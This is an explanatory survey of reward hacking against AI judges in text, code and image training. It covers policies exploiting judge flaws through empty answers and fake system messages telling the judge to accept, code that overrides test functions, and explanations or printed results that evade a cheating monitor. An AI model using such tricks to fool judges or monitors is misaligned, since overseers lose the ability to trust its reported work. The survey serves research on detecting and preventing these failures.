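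Lyu and colleagues express exposure as a number of outputs per training step. Their runs produced 256 outputs per step, eight for each of 32 problems. If a policy produces a pattern in 2 per cent of its outputs and the judge accepts it 60 per cent of the time, about five outputs per step show the pattern and about three earn a reward (256 × 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 3.1). A pattern that the judge always accepts but the policy produces only once in 10,000 outputs earns a reward about once in 40 steps.

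The researchers studied 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues and the empty opener from Zhao and colleagues. The patterns included lone symbols, gibberish, bare claims to be correct, and fake system messages telling the judge to say yes. For each of seven judges, the researchers took one typical string per pattern and recorded how often the judge accepted it on 471 problems. They used exact strings because a judge's error rate on one string could differ by up to 67 percentage points from its average on that kind of pattern.

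Next, Lyu and colleagues needed a policy that produced the patterns often enough to matter. Only 19 of the 174,760 answers sampled from their 1.5-billion-parameter policy matched any of the 14 patterns, so they planted the patterns before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some of these with the flawed strings. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the examples, and they trained three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared once at each level. This separated how often the policy produced a pattern from how readily a judge accepted it. They then sampled each version 4,000 times per set of problems to measure how often it produced each pattern, and recorded their exposure scores before reinforcement learning began.

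The researchers did 36 main runs of 300 steps each, all on problems with whole-number answers. Every ten steps they tested the policy on 100 problems, twice each, using a hidden exact checker as the gold standard. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of outputs that showed it and passed the judge despite being wrong had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two tests in a row.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is false-positive rate multiplied by propensity. Ranking the patterns by false-positive rate alone identified the first one exploited in 6 runs, and ranking them by propensity alone did so in 2. In 5 runs, the first pattern exploited ranked highest on neither measure.

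False-positive rate is much better at the easier task of predicting which patterns the policy will exploit at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, Lyu and colleagues compared pairs of patterns, one that the policy exploited and one that it didn't. Exposure ranked the exploited pattern higher in 97 per cent of pairs, false-positive rate in 94 per cent and propensity in 85 per cent. Most patterns are harmless because the judge hardly ever accepts them, so an ordinary test of the judge already rules them out. A ranking that treated less accurate judges as riskier was right in only 38 per cent of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

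Exposure also helps explain why Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was easier to exploit than the original. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63 per cent of problems, and the original accepted it on 13 per cent. For "Thought process:" the rates were 61 and 37 per cent. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs. It exploited the original in one, the only run in which a pattern's exposure was high enough. Huang and colleagues had reported averages for whole families of patterns, which hid much of this difference. The two judges still had different prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning was responsible.

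In a sharper test, Lyu and colleagues did six more runs with only two planted patterns each, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples. In each pair, one pattern was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. In one run, the policy claimed to have checked the answer with "advanced algorithms" in 2.1 per cent of its outputs, and the judge accepted this claim 61 per cent of the time. It made an empty promise of a proof in 0.6 per cent of outputs, and the judge accepted this 90 per cent of the time. The first pattern had an exposure of 3.3, against 1.4 for the second, and it won. Exposure predicted the winner in all six runs, including two in which the more common pattern had the lower exposure and lost.

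Exposure also roughly predicted the timing. Doubling a pattern's exposure about halved the number of steps before the policy exploited it, which is consistent with takeoff needing a roughly fixed number of rewarded examples. The winning patterns in the main runs had collected between 234 and 804 such examples by takeoff. The researchers' formula predicts that the pattern in the worked example, with an exposure of 3.1, would take off around step 90, with a likely range of about step 50 to step 165. In the six two-pattern runs, takeoff came within the predicted range but always earlier than its centre.

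### Why hard problems matter

All 12 main runs in which the policy exploited the judge used hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Lyu and colleagues also ran the four main judges on easy problems, which the untrained policy had solved five to seven times. The policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems in 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, and only on the easy problems in none.

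The explanation lies in how GRPO turns rewards into updates. Suppose an accepted output earns 1 and a rejected one 0, and let q be the share of a group that the judge accepts. An accepted output is then 1 − q above the group's average. These runs kept the division by the spread of the rewards, which for eight outputs is √(8q(1 − q)/7), so the advantage of an accepted output is

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

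An accepted output's advantage is about 2.5 if the judge accepts only that output in a group of eight, and 0.35 if the judge accepts seven. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of the outputs on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so a successful trick had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems.

Rejected outputs also affect training. Each has a negative advantage, −√(7q/(8(1 − q))), and this penalty grows as the rest of the group does better. On hard problems, with q at 0.2, the earlier pattern that the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time gains 1.87 when accepted and loses 0.47 when rejected, an average gain of 0.94. On easy problems, with q at 0.65, it gains 0.69 and loses 1.27, an average loss of about 0.1. Training would therefore strengthen the pattern on the hard problems and weaken it on the easy ones.

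A pattern therefore becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's typical output. This is why patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not become more common on easy problems. When Lyu and colleagues built this comparison into their score, the score separated exploited patterns from the others slightly better than exposure alone did. Leaving out the division by the spread, as *Olmo 3* does, would reduce but not remove the difference between hard and easy problems.

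The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so they may have differed in more than difficulty. Even within a single source, though, judges accepted far fewer outputs on the hard problems. If the result holds more widely, it is awkward for developers, because a model has the most to learn from problems it usually fails.

### Blocking one pattern, and later takeovers

Developers who find a flaw will usually block it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four runs, each time adding a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most readily, but the policy had been exploiting a different pattern and did so again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited. The policy switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

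Exposure correctly predicted the new winning pattern in three of the four runs, while false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the fourth run, exposure pointed to the fake system message, which the judge accepted 30 per cent of the time. But the judge already accepted 26 per cent of the policy's ordinary outputs, so the fake message had almost no advantage over an ordinary output.

In six runs, a second pattern took off after the first, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. In one of these runs, the policy first exploited "{", which the judge accepted on 69 per cent of problems. Ten steps later "Thought process:" also took off, with an acceptance rate of 86 per cent. Once most answers in a group are braces, the average reward rises towards 0.69, and a pattern has to score above that to be reinforced. Which flaw the policy exploits first therefore depends on exposure,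 but the false-positive rate matters more later in the run.

For the second pattern to take over, the policy must also still be producing it. In another run, empty promises of a proof had a much higher false-positive rate than the first pattern, but the policy had already stopped producing them, so the first pattern remained dominant.

### Planted patterns and natural ones

The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers planted the patterns in the fine-tuning data. In the main runs, the flawed strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than anyone would expect in ordinary data. In three control runs with no planted patterns, against the judge most easily fooled, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps. Another run without planted patterns used the judge that had failed for Huang and colleagues, and only 5 of its 76,800 outputs contained any of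 the patterns.

The policy in Huang and colleagues' study found "{" without such help. It was larger and produced far more outputs. At one batch of 8,192 per iteration, it had written about 3.7 million by iteration 450, nearly 50 times as many as in a whole run by Lyu and colleagues. At the natural rate that Lyu and colleagues measured in their own policy, a batch of that size would contain about one flawed output. The two policies may produce such strings at very different rates, but the comparison suggests that 300 small steps without exploitation are little reassurance about a long, large run.

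Lyu and colleagues tested a single small policy on one kind of mathematics, and looked only for 14 patterns they already knew, all of them more or less empty answers. Exposure should in principle also apply to Su's headers and bullets, but nobody has measured it for a style that leaves an answer in place, or for more elaborate deceptions such as citing an invented policy. Newer judges may also be harder to exploit. Lyu and colleagues considered Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, but dropped it because it accepted only two of the strings, neither on more than 1.5 per cent of problems.

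*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* plants the flaw in the judge instead of altering the policy. The researchers gave a bonus of 0.5 to any response with a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed layout or self-praise, and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions and on instruction-following. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. In the medical run that rewarded self-praise, its final score on a health benchmark was 36.1, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before any training.

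Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478, and the paper explains the timing differently from Lyu and colleagues. It compares how often each feature appeared in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. Features that tended to accompany good responses were exploited early, apparently because training reinforced them along with the rest of the response. On the instruction-following task, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful responses, and their exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful responses, and its exploitation began at step 478. For the two runs without exploitation, the paper suggests a reason much closer to exposure, that the policy rarely produced the feature. The two accounts are compatible, because a feature that accompanies good answers appears more often as the policy improves, which increases its exposure.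 Six onsets are too few to show how much each factor contributes.

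## Code: comments, explanations and printed results that sway the judge

Unlike most prose, code can be tested by running it, and no comment or explanation can make a failed test pass. Developers who train a model to write code therefore usually base the reward on tests and add an AI judge for what tests do badly. The judge can rate qualities such as readability, score tasks that have no tests, or look for outputs that pass the tests by cheating.

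*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) points out that a test only passes or fails a program, so it cannot rank two failed attempts, and that tests taken from real projects are often too specific or unrelated to the bug. Tests also accept wrong answers. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had AI models look for incorrect bug fixes that would still pass the tests in 49 tasks from real software projects. Claude Sonnet 4 found one for 22.4 per cent of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8 per cent. A language model then wrote extra tests to close the gaps, and a judge assessed which of them worked. Of the 61 approvals that could be checked by running the tests, 30 were wrong.

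Judges are better at spotting obvious cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents tasks on which they could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. A judge was highly effective at detecting such cheating in unambiguous cases, and hidden extra tests did little to improve detection. But the study tested finished models, none of which had trained against the judge.

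### Superficial changes to fixed programs

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, measured how far a judge's verdict depends on features that do not affect what a program does. For each of five programming languages they took 200 beginners' contest problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution written by people. They removed all comments and then made one of six changes:

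- a comment reading "correct code"
- a comment implying that an expert wrote the program
- a comment implying that a beginner wrote it
- comments that misdescribe the task
- random strings of letters as variable names
- an extra function that the program never uses

Six judges saw the task and the program, but no tests or reference solution. The "correct code" comment had the strongest effect in a program's favour. The table shows how often four of the judges accepted Python programs with and without the comment.

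| Judge | Correct programs accepted | With the comment | Incorrect programs accepted | With the comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.2% | 36.9% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 88.1% | 36.5% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 82.8% | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% | 83.3% | 16.5% | 41.9% |

The comment made the judges more lenient towards both correct and incorrect programs. Their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed, though Llama's improved because it had been too strict. Under GRPO, only the outputs with the comment would benefit, so training would reinforce the comment, even though its effect might look harmless on a fixed test set.

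Adding unused functions had a similar effect when there were enough of them. One moved the verdicts in no consistent direction, but eight raised Gemini's acceptance of incorrect Python programs from 36.5 to 53.4 per cent. Moon and colleagues could not separate this effect from a general preference for longer code. Comments that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect, cutting GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs from 86.5 to 59.8 per cent. Rejecting correct programs is unfair to human programmers, but it matters less in training, where a policy would lose reward for such comments and stop writing them.

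Larger judges were sometimes easier to sway. GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama reacted more strongly to misdescribed tasks than their smaller versions, although the larger Llama was slightly less affected by the comment "correct code". Asking Gemini to write test cases before scoring protected it modestly. The "correct code" comment then raised its acceptance of incorrect programs by 6.7 percentage points instead of 11.7, but its accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6 to 66.8 per cent.

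All six judges date from early 2025 or earlier. The study measured how judges react to these features but not how often a policy would produce them, and exposure depends on both.

### Code that cannot run

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge that accepted "Thought Process:" in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run also accepts much code that is not valid Python. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) repeated an earlier evaluation of a 7-billion-parameter model and two versions of it trained with GRPO, one rewarded by tests and the other by this judge. In the original evaluation, on 421 problems, more than 99 per cent of each model's answers were valid Python. In the repeat, the untrained model did as well as before, but 63 per cent of the test-trained model's answers and 67 per cent of the judge-trained model's were invalid, mostly because of an extra closing bracket.

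Even with a reference solution for every problem, the judge's score for the judge-trained model fell only from 96.7 to 94.0 per cent. This score counts a problem as solved if the judge accepts at least one of 32 answers, so it can stay high even when most answers are bad. But the judge also accepted 61 per cent of the model's individual invalid answers, compared with 83 per cent of its valid ones.

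The damage does not look like reward hacking, because the test-trained model had the same fault and both trained models had written valid code in the original evaluation. A problem with saving or loading the models would fit these facts, but Fetanat did not have the records needed to identify the cause.

In a controlled version of the test, Fetanat added one surplus bracket to each of the untrained model's answers, and the judge's acceptance rate fell from 84 to 60 per cent. Training against this judge would therefore not normally lead a model to add stray brackets. The result still shows that a developer watching only the judge's score could miss a serious fault. A smaller judge from the same family detected more faults, accepting only about 30 per cent of the judge-trained model's invalid answers.

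Fetanat recommends reporting the share of answers that pass a syntax check, which needs no tests and does not run the code. Static checks, which inspect a program without running it, can also supply the reward. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that a reward from static checking improved three of the four models they trained.

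### Training with a judge that penalises cheating

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with and without a judge. Each run used 400 steps of GRPO on 992 programming problems, and they repeated each experiment ten times with the problems in a different order. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for being valid Python and another 3 for passing the tests. The prompt named the function that would run the tests. If the model's program defined a function with the same name, that function replaced the real one, so the model could pass with tests that checked nothing. Without a judge, it learned to cheat this way in all ten runs.

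The researchers then added a frozen judge, Qwen3 235B, which rated each output for signs of cheating. If the rating passed a threshold, the output lost 3 points, as much as it could gain by passing the tests. In the judge's instructions, the researchers described cheating in general but not this loophole, and warned it not to trust comments or explanations in the output. On a fixed test set, the judge was right 85.7 per cent of the time, wrongly flagging 3.5 per cent of honest outputs and missing about a third of the cheating ones.

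Most runs still ended in cheating. After training, the policy solved problems only slightly better than before, and much worse than a policy trained without the loophole. To find out what had changed, Wong and colleagues had language models list and count features of the outputs. The table compares cheating outputs from runs with and without the judge. In the last column, a negative correlation means the judge tended to miss cheating outputs with that feature, and a positive correlation means it tended to catch them.

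| Feature of cheating outputs | Without judge | With judge | Correlation with judge being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation section after the code | 5% | 29% | −0.03 |
| Printed test results with labels | 5% | 21% | −0.03 |
| Printed message that all tests passed | 0% | 2% | −0.04 |
| No text before the code | 90% | 64% | −0.13 |
| Introductory text before the code | 20% | 37% | +0.13 |
| Comment admitting that the code is broken or unfinished | 42% | 6% | +0.17 |

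Explanations and labelled printouts make a cheating program look like careful work, and Wong and colleagues conclude that such simple tricks can fool a judge. Both features became much more common, but the correlations are tiny, so neither alone explains much of the judge's failure. Introductory text also became more common, even though the judge was better at catching outputs that had it. Comments admitting a fault had the strongest correlation, and they almost disappeared. The policy may therefore have escaped the penalty as much by dropping these admissions as by adding explanations and labelled printouts.

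Nobody tested these features by adding them to otherwise identical cheating programs, as Moon and colleagues did with ordinary programs, so we cannot tell from the correlations which features changed the judge's verdicts.

The evasion also worked on judges that weren't used in training. In the three runs the researchers checked, accuracy fell by 43 per cent for the training judge and by 30 to 34 per cent for three judges from other developers. The policy had therefore not just learned the quirks of one model.

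### Judges with random errors

Wong and colleagues also ran a control to test whether the judge failed because it made too many errors or because the policy could learn to cause them. They simulated judges by taking the correct verdict for each output and flipping it at random, so that the judges were right 90, 70 or 50 per cent of the time. No feature of an output affected the chance of an error, so the policy could not learn to cause one. The 70 and 90 per cent judges suppressed cheating and improved the policy's honest performance at least as well as real judges of the same or higher accuracy.

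The 90 per cent judge worked because it made cheating earn less than honest attempts. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points before any penalty, but if the judge catches it 90 per cent of the time, it earns 0.8 on average. At the stage when cheating usually rose sharply, an honest attempt succeeded about 35 per cent of the time and earned an average of about 1.25 points after wrongful penalties.

The 70 per cent judge is the more informative comparison. By the same arithmetic, cheating earned 1.4 under this judge and an honest attempt earned 0.65. Under the real judge, with its error rates from before training, cheating earned about 1.5 and an honest attempt about 1.4. The artificial judge caught about the same share of cheats as the real one and wrongly penalised far more honest work, so it should have done worse. It did at least as well, which is good evidence that a judge's accuracy before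 training matters less than whether the policy can learn to cause its errors.

Developers cannot build such a judge, because it would need the right answer before making each error. Rotating real judges would imitate it only if the judges made different mistakes, and only as far as those mistakes differed. The evasion carried over to other judges, which suggests that they share many of their mistakes.

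### Stronger judges, written reasoning and easier problems

Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, a larger and more capable model, were both right about 85 per cent of the time on the fixed test set, but GLM 5.1 did better as a judge in training. The policy honestly solved 19.4 per cent of the test problems after training against GLM 5.1, compared with 12.7 per cent after training against Qwen3 235B. Across the four judges that Wong and colleagues compared, the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training, though the researchers want more judges tested before anyone relies on this pattern.

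Reasoning in writing before the verdict made Qwen3 235B a more accurate judge by the end of training and GLM 5.1 a less accurate one. With reasoning, GLM 5.1 appeared more easily swayed by comments that justified replacing the tests. This fits Huang and colleagues' suspicion that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to influence the verdict.

Dropping flagged outputs from the update instead of penalising them did not make the judge more effective. Even a perfect detector used this way failed in four of ten runs. It removed every successful cheat but kept outputs that replaced the tests and also solved the problem, so training continued to reinforce replacing the tests.

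Easier problems reduced cheating. Without a judge, the policy cheated in 60 per cent of runs on the easiest problem set, compared with 100 per cent on the standard set. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that flawed patterns spread mainly on problems the policy usually fails.

### When a judge supplies the main reward

In Wong and colleagues' runs, the tests created the incentive to cheat and the judge only added a penalty. There is less evidence about training mainly on a judge's opinion of code than about training on a judge's opinion of text. A few such runs with code have gone wrong, but none of the studies below documents a policy learning a specific trick like "Thought Process:".

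The most encouraging result is in *CodeScaler*, where Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced tests with a reward model during training and got higher-scoring policies. They trained the reward model on outputs saved from an earlier training run to predict from the code alone whether a program would pass its tests. They also gave zero reward to any output without a single block of valid code. On four coding benchmarks scored with real tests, an 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 38.6, against 37.0 after training with tests, and a 14-billion-parameter policy averaged 43.4 against 39.1.

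Two existing reward models did worse than tests. In a longer run with one, a general-purpose model, the outputs became extremely long and training collapsed. The reward also fell sharply, so this was not over-optimization. With the other, built for code, the policy's performance declined steadily, but Zhu and colleagues do not say what the policy had learned to write. Adding the validity check to the general-purpose model improved its results in a shorter run, but most of the remaining gap closed only when the researchers switched to their own reward model.

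Shum and colleagues saw a similar contrast with agents that fix bugs in real software. Two reward models were almost equally good at best-of-n selection, raising the share of solved tasks by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. In reinforcement learning, the agent improved steadily with one but collapsed with the other. The model that led to collapse was worse at separating successes from failures across all attempts, and its scores matched the actual chance of success much less closely. Best-of-n depends only on which attempt scores highest, while GRPO uses every score in the group. Here too, Shum and colleagues attribute the collapse to unreliable scores and do not identify a pattern that the policy exploited.

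Experiments with prompted judges provide even less evidence. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026), the companion to the study of invalid code, reports three runs in which a judge's verdict was the only reward for code. The judges already gave the untrained model more than 95 per cent, and the measured gains were between 0.24 and 1.43 percentage points. Fetanat withheld the trained models' test results after finding faults in the program that ran the tests, so nobody knows whether the models got better at coding, got better at pleasing the judge, or hardly changed.

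## Images: saturated colours, textures and distorted objects that score well

Developers usually train image generators against AI judges, because most of what people want from a picture can't be tested the way a program can be tested by running it. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, sort these judges into three groups. Preference scorers, such as the widely used PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score), are trained on people's choices to predict which images people like. They start from an encoder such as CLIP, which turns images and texts into comparable lists of numbers. Object detectors, such as Grounding DINO, check whether the things named in the prompt appear in the image. Multimodal language models, which take in images as well as text, answer questions about an image or score it directly.

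### Two training routes

Most of the generators in these experiments start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. Developers can train such a generator by reinforcement learning, which uses only the judge's scores, as in the text and code experiments. But most image judges are neural networks, so developers can also calculate how a small change to any pixel would change the score. They can then pass this information, called the gradient, back through the denoising steps to adjust the generator's weights. Each update then changes the images in whatever direction raises the score fastest.

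*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) found that training on the judge's gradient raised one judge's scores more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning did. Direct access to the gradient may also make reward hacking more likely, a hypothesis from an earlier study that Hong and colleagues cite. This is plausible because a gradient can point towards flaws that no image has yet shown, while reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the generator already produces.

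Clark and colleagues also used the gradient to fool the image classifier ResNet-50. They asked a generator for a mouse, but rewarded it when the classifier labelled the result "cat". After training, the generator drew a mouse-shaped animal with cat-like textures. This shows what training with the gradient can produce, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would do less damage at the same reward.

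### Drawings, cartoons and near-identical images

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) is one of the first reports of training an image generator by reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. Their judge was the LAION aesthetics predictor, a simple model fitted to 176,000 human ratings, in which the top-rated images were mostly artworks. The generator stopped producing naturalistic pictures and made artistic drawings instead.

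In another experiment, a multimodal language model called LLaVA described each image, and the reward was the similarity between its description and the prompt. The images came to match prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" much better, but nearly all of them became more like cartoons or artworks. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator's training data mostly showed such scenes as cartoons, or that LLaVA recognises cartoons more easily. When the prompt specified a number of animals, the generator could fool LLaVA by writing the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals.

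Clark and colleagues trained against the same aesthetics predictor using the gradient route. The images improved at first and then became nearly identical to one another. Training against HPS made images more colourful and less photorealistic. Preference judges in general led the generator to add detail even when the prompt was for a simple drawing.

Gains under one judge carried over only partly to another. Training against HPS raised the average HPS score from 0.270 to 0.347, while training against PickScore raised it only to 0.288, less than a quarter of the gain. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since two judges can reward different real qualities.

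The loss of variety may come from the training objective rather than the judge. Clark and colleagues tried to prevent it by randomly switching off as much as 95 per cent of the aesthetic judge's internal signals, but the images still became alike. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that this could not have worked, because it only replaces one score to maximise with another. Even with a perfect judge, a model trained only to maximise its average score does best by producing the top-scoring image every time.

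### What a KL penalty preserves

A KL penalty can help preserve variety and image quality. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to a newer family of generators, which turn a given piece of starting noise into an image without further randomness. They added random noise at each step so that the generator could explore, and trained it with three rewards. One used object detection to check counts, colours and positions, another used a text-reading program to check the spelling on signs, and the third was PickScore. The untrained generator scored 4.07 on DeQA, a held-out judge of image quality.

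| Reward | Before training | After, no penalty | After, with penalty | DeQA, no penalty | DeQA, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object checks | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Text on signs | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

With the penalty, the generator gained almost as much reward and kept its image quality, but training took longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that a penalty is not equivalent to stopping early. Gao and colleagues found no such advantage for language models. The results may differ because a check for four giraffes does not constrain the rest of the picture, so the generator can earn full reward without moving far from its original style. Clark and colleagues, who used preference judges and the gradient route, found that scaling down the learned weight changes after training was more effective than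 either the penalty or early stopping.

Training on PickScore did not lower the DeQA score, even without a penalty, but without one the model produced nearly the same picture from different starting noise. Liu and colleagues suspect that their quality measures overlap with PickScore. If so, the measures could miss a decline in quality. They also occasionally saw reward hacking on certain prompts despite the penalty.

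*GDRO* (2026) describes a generator trained with Flow-GRPO that enlarged and straightened its lettering until the text-reading program gave it a perfect score. The text dominated the image, and other details disappeared. User studies and an automated judge both indicated that overall image quality fell as the reward rose.

GRPO can make a preference judge's errors more damaging. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the HPS score kept rising while the images became severely over-saturated from around step 160. With UnifiedReward, a multimodal language model used as a judge, the images drifted towards an unnatural dark style. The paper attributes this partly to GRPO dividing by the spread of scores within a group. If two images score 0.300 and two score 0.302, they get the same advantages as if they had scored 0.1 and 0.9, so a trivial preference for brighter colours can have as much effect as a real difference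 in quality. HPS scores were closer together than UnifiedReward scores, and the images degraded sooner in training with HPS. Comparing images in pairs kept the scores further apart and preserved the generator's original style.

### Textures and stripes

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify the visual damage that each of four judges causes. They trained a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 by the gradient route, then used a multimodal language model to summarise the faults in images from runs that had gone wrong. Human experts labelled examples of each type. The table also shows how often each judge predicted people's choices between images on fixed test sets. CLIP here means the plain encoder, using the similarity it measures between image and prompt as the score. ICT is a newer judge of how well an image matches its prompt,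 and HP is a newer preference scorer.

| Judge | Human choices predicted | Damage to images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.3% | Pixelated textures, blur and lost detail |
| HPS | 72.9% | Heavy saturation, distorted sharpness, vertical stripes |
| ICT | 87.6% | Overly smooth transitions and little depth |
| HP | 88.5% | Artifacts along edges, over-saturated colour transitions |

The stripes under HPS came closest to a regular grid in these experiments. Each judge produced much the same damage under several optimization methods, which suggests that the judge determines the pattern. ICT caused the mildest damage.

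Texture can also come from the reward or the training method, even when no AI judge has made an error. When Black and colleagues rewarded images for staying large after compression, the generator added fine noise and sharp edges, which are hard to compress. Clark and colleagues optimised a similar reward further and got images whose strong textures overwhelmed the subject, including one of an octopus with more than eight arms.

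The randomness that reinforcement learning adds to the denoising steps is another source. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes research showing that too much randomness leaves noise in the finished image, which a judge may score as fine detail. The gradient route does not need this added randomness, so the randomness is unlikely to have caused the stripes.

### One explanation, and what people preferred

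Ba and colleagues propose two causes of reward hacking in images. One is that the highest score an acceptable image can reach varies by prompt, while the usual methods push every prompt towards the same target. For example, the highest-scoring acceptable picture of a foggy street might score 0.7, and that of a parrot 0.9. Pushing the foggy street's score above 0.7 would then make the picture unacceptable.

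The researchers present a proof, but this part of the argument is true almost by definition. The problem occurs because training doesn't stop when a prompt reaches its own ceiling. The shared target is not quite the cause, since the researchers' formula for the usual objective is a constant minus the reward, and changing the constant doesn't affect the updates.

Their remedy gives each prompt its own target. Before training, the generator makes 50 images per prompt, and the method discards any image if another scores at least as high with every judge and higher with at least one. Training then moves the scores of weaker images towards those of the remaining set, so the first targets are scores the generator could already reach before training.

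The other proposed cause is weak judges. In a run that began with all four judges, GPT-4o inspected the images every 100 steps for the known types of damage. It attributed damage to HPS at step 200 and to CLIP at step 600. Each time, the system removed that judge and restored an earlier version of the generator. Training with the remaining judges, ICT and HP, then stayed stable up to step 800, when the method moved to a second phase with targets drawn from new images.

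This fits the idea that more accurate judges are safer, but the evidence has weaknesses. ICT, HP and one of the two data sets used to rank the judges came from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. The evidence against HPS is also unclear. On one prompt, human experts judged that the damage from HPS began at step 200, yet the average HPS score fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.224 at step 500. Reward hacking should have raised that score.

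Ba and colleagues also had ten people compare images for 300 prompts. They preferred images from the full method to those from the untrained generator 76 per cent of the time, to those from training on HPS alone 74 per cent, to those from training on HP alone 61 per cent, and to those from training on a single weighted mix of all four judges 80 per cent. The preference was weakest against HP alone, which supports the claim about accurate judges. The comparison tested the whole method at once, so it cannot show how much the separate targets contributed.

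*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) names a different root cause, drift away from the "manifold", roughly the set of realistic images. The only annotator in its human comparison was one of the paper's authors.

### Distorted objects under every judge

Hong and colleagues compared the three groups of judges on one generator, Janus-Pro, which builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds text. They trained it by reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: HPS, Grounding DINO, a combination of the two, and ORM, a multimodal language model that checks whether an image matches its prompt. They show only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

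Each reward mostly improved the qualities it measured. HPS produced vivid backgrounds and unrealistic, over-saturated colours. The HPS score and a separate aesthetic score rose, but the images matched their prompts less well. Grounding DINO and ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, and scores for aesthetics and human preference fell. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours were still over-saturated.

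Distorted objects appeared under all four rewards. Hong and colleagues show misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether judges detect such faults, they assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one image that people judged clean and one they judged distorted, both for the same prompt. The table shows how often each judge scored the clean image higher and how often it scored the distorted one higher.

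| Judge | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |

With ties counted as half right, accuracy ranged from 39 per cent for MANIQA, a judge of image quality, to 68 per cent for ImageReward, a preference scorer. HPS and DeQA were no more accurate than random guessing could be on this many pairs. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in more than 70 per cent of pairs, but usually scored the clean image higher in the rest. Only Aesthetic Score and MANIQA gave the distorted image the higher score more often than not.

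Hong and colleagues call the distortions a deeper form of reward hacking, but most of these results suggest that the judges fail to penalise distortion, not that they reward it. A tied score gives training no reason to add or remove distortions. The 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro even became more realistic under every reward, according to GPT-4o's ratings on the WISE benchmark. The over-saturated colours are a clearer case of reward hacking. After training on HPS, the 7-billion-parameter version's aesthetic rating on WISE rose from 0.55 to 0.65, while its realism rating fell from 0.55 to 0.47.

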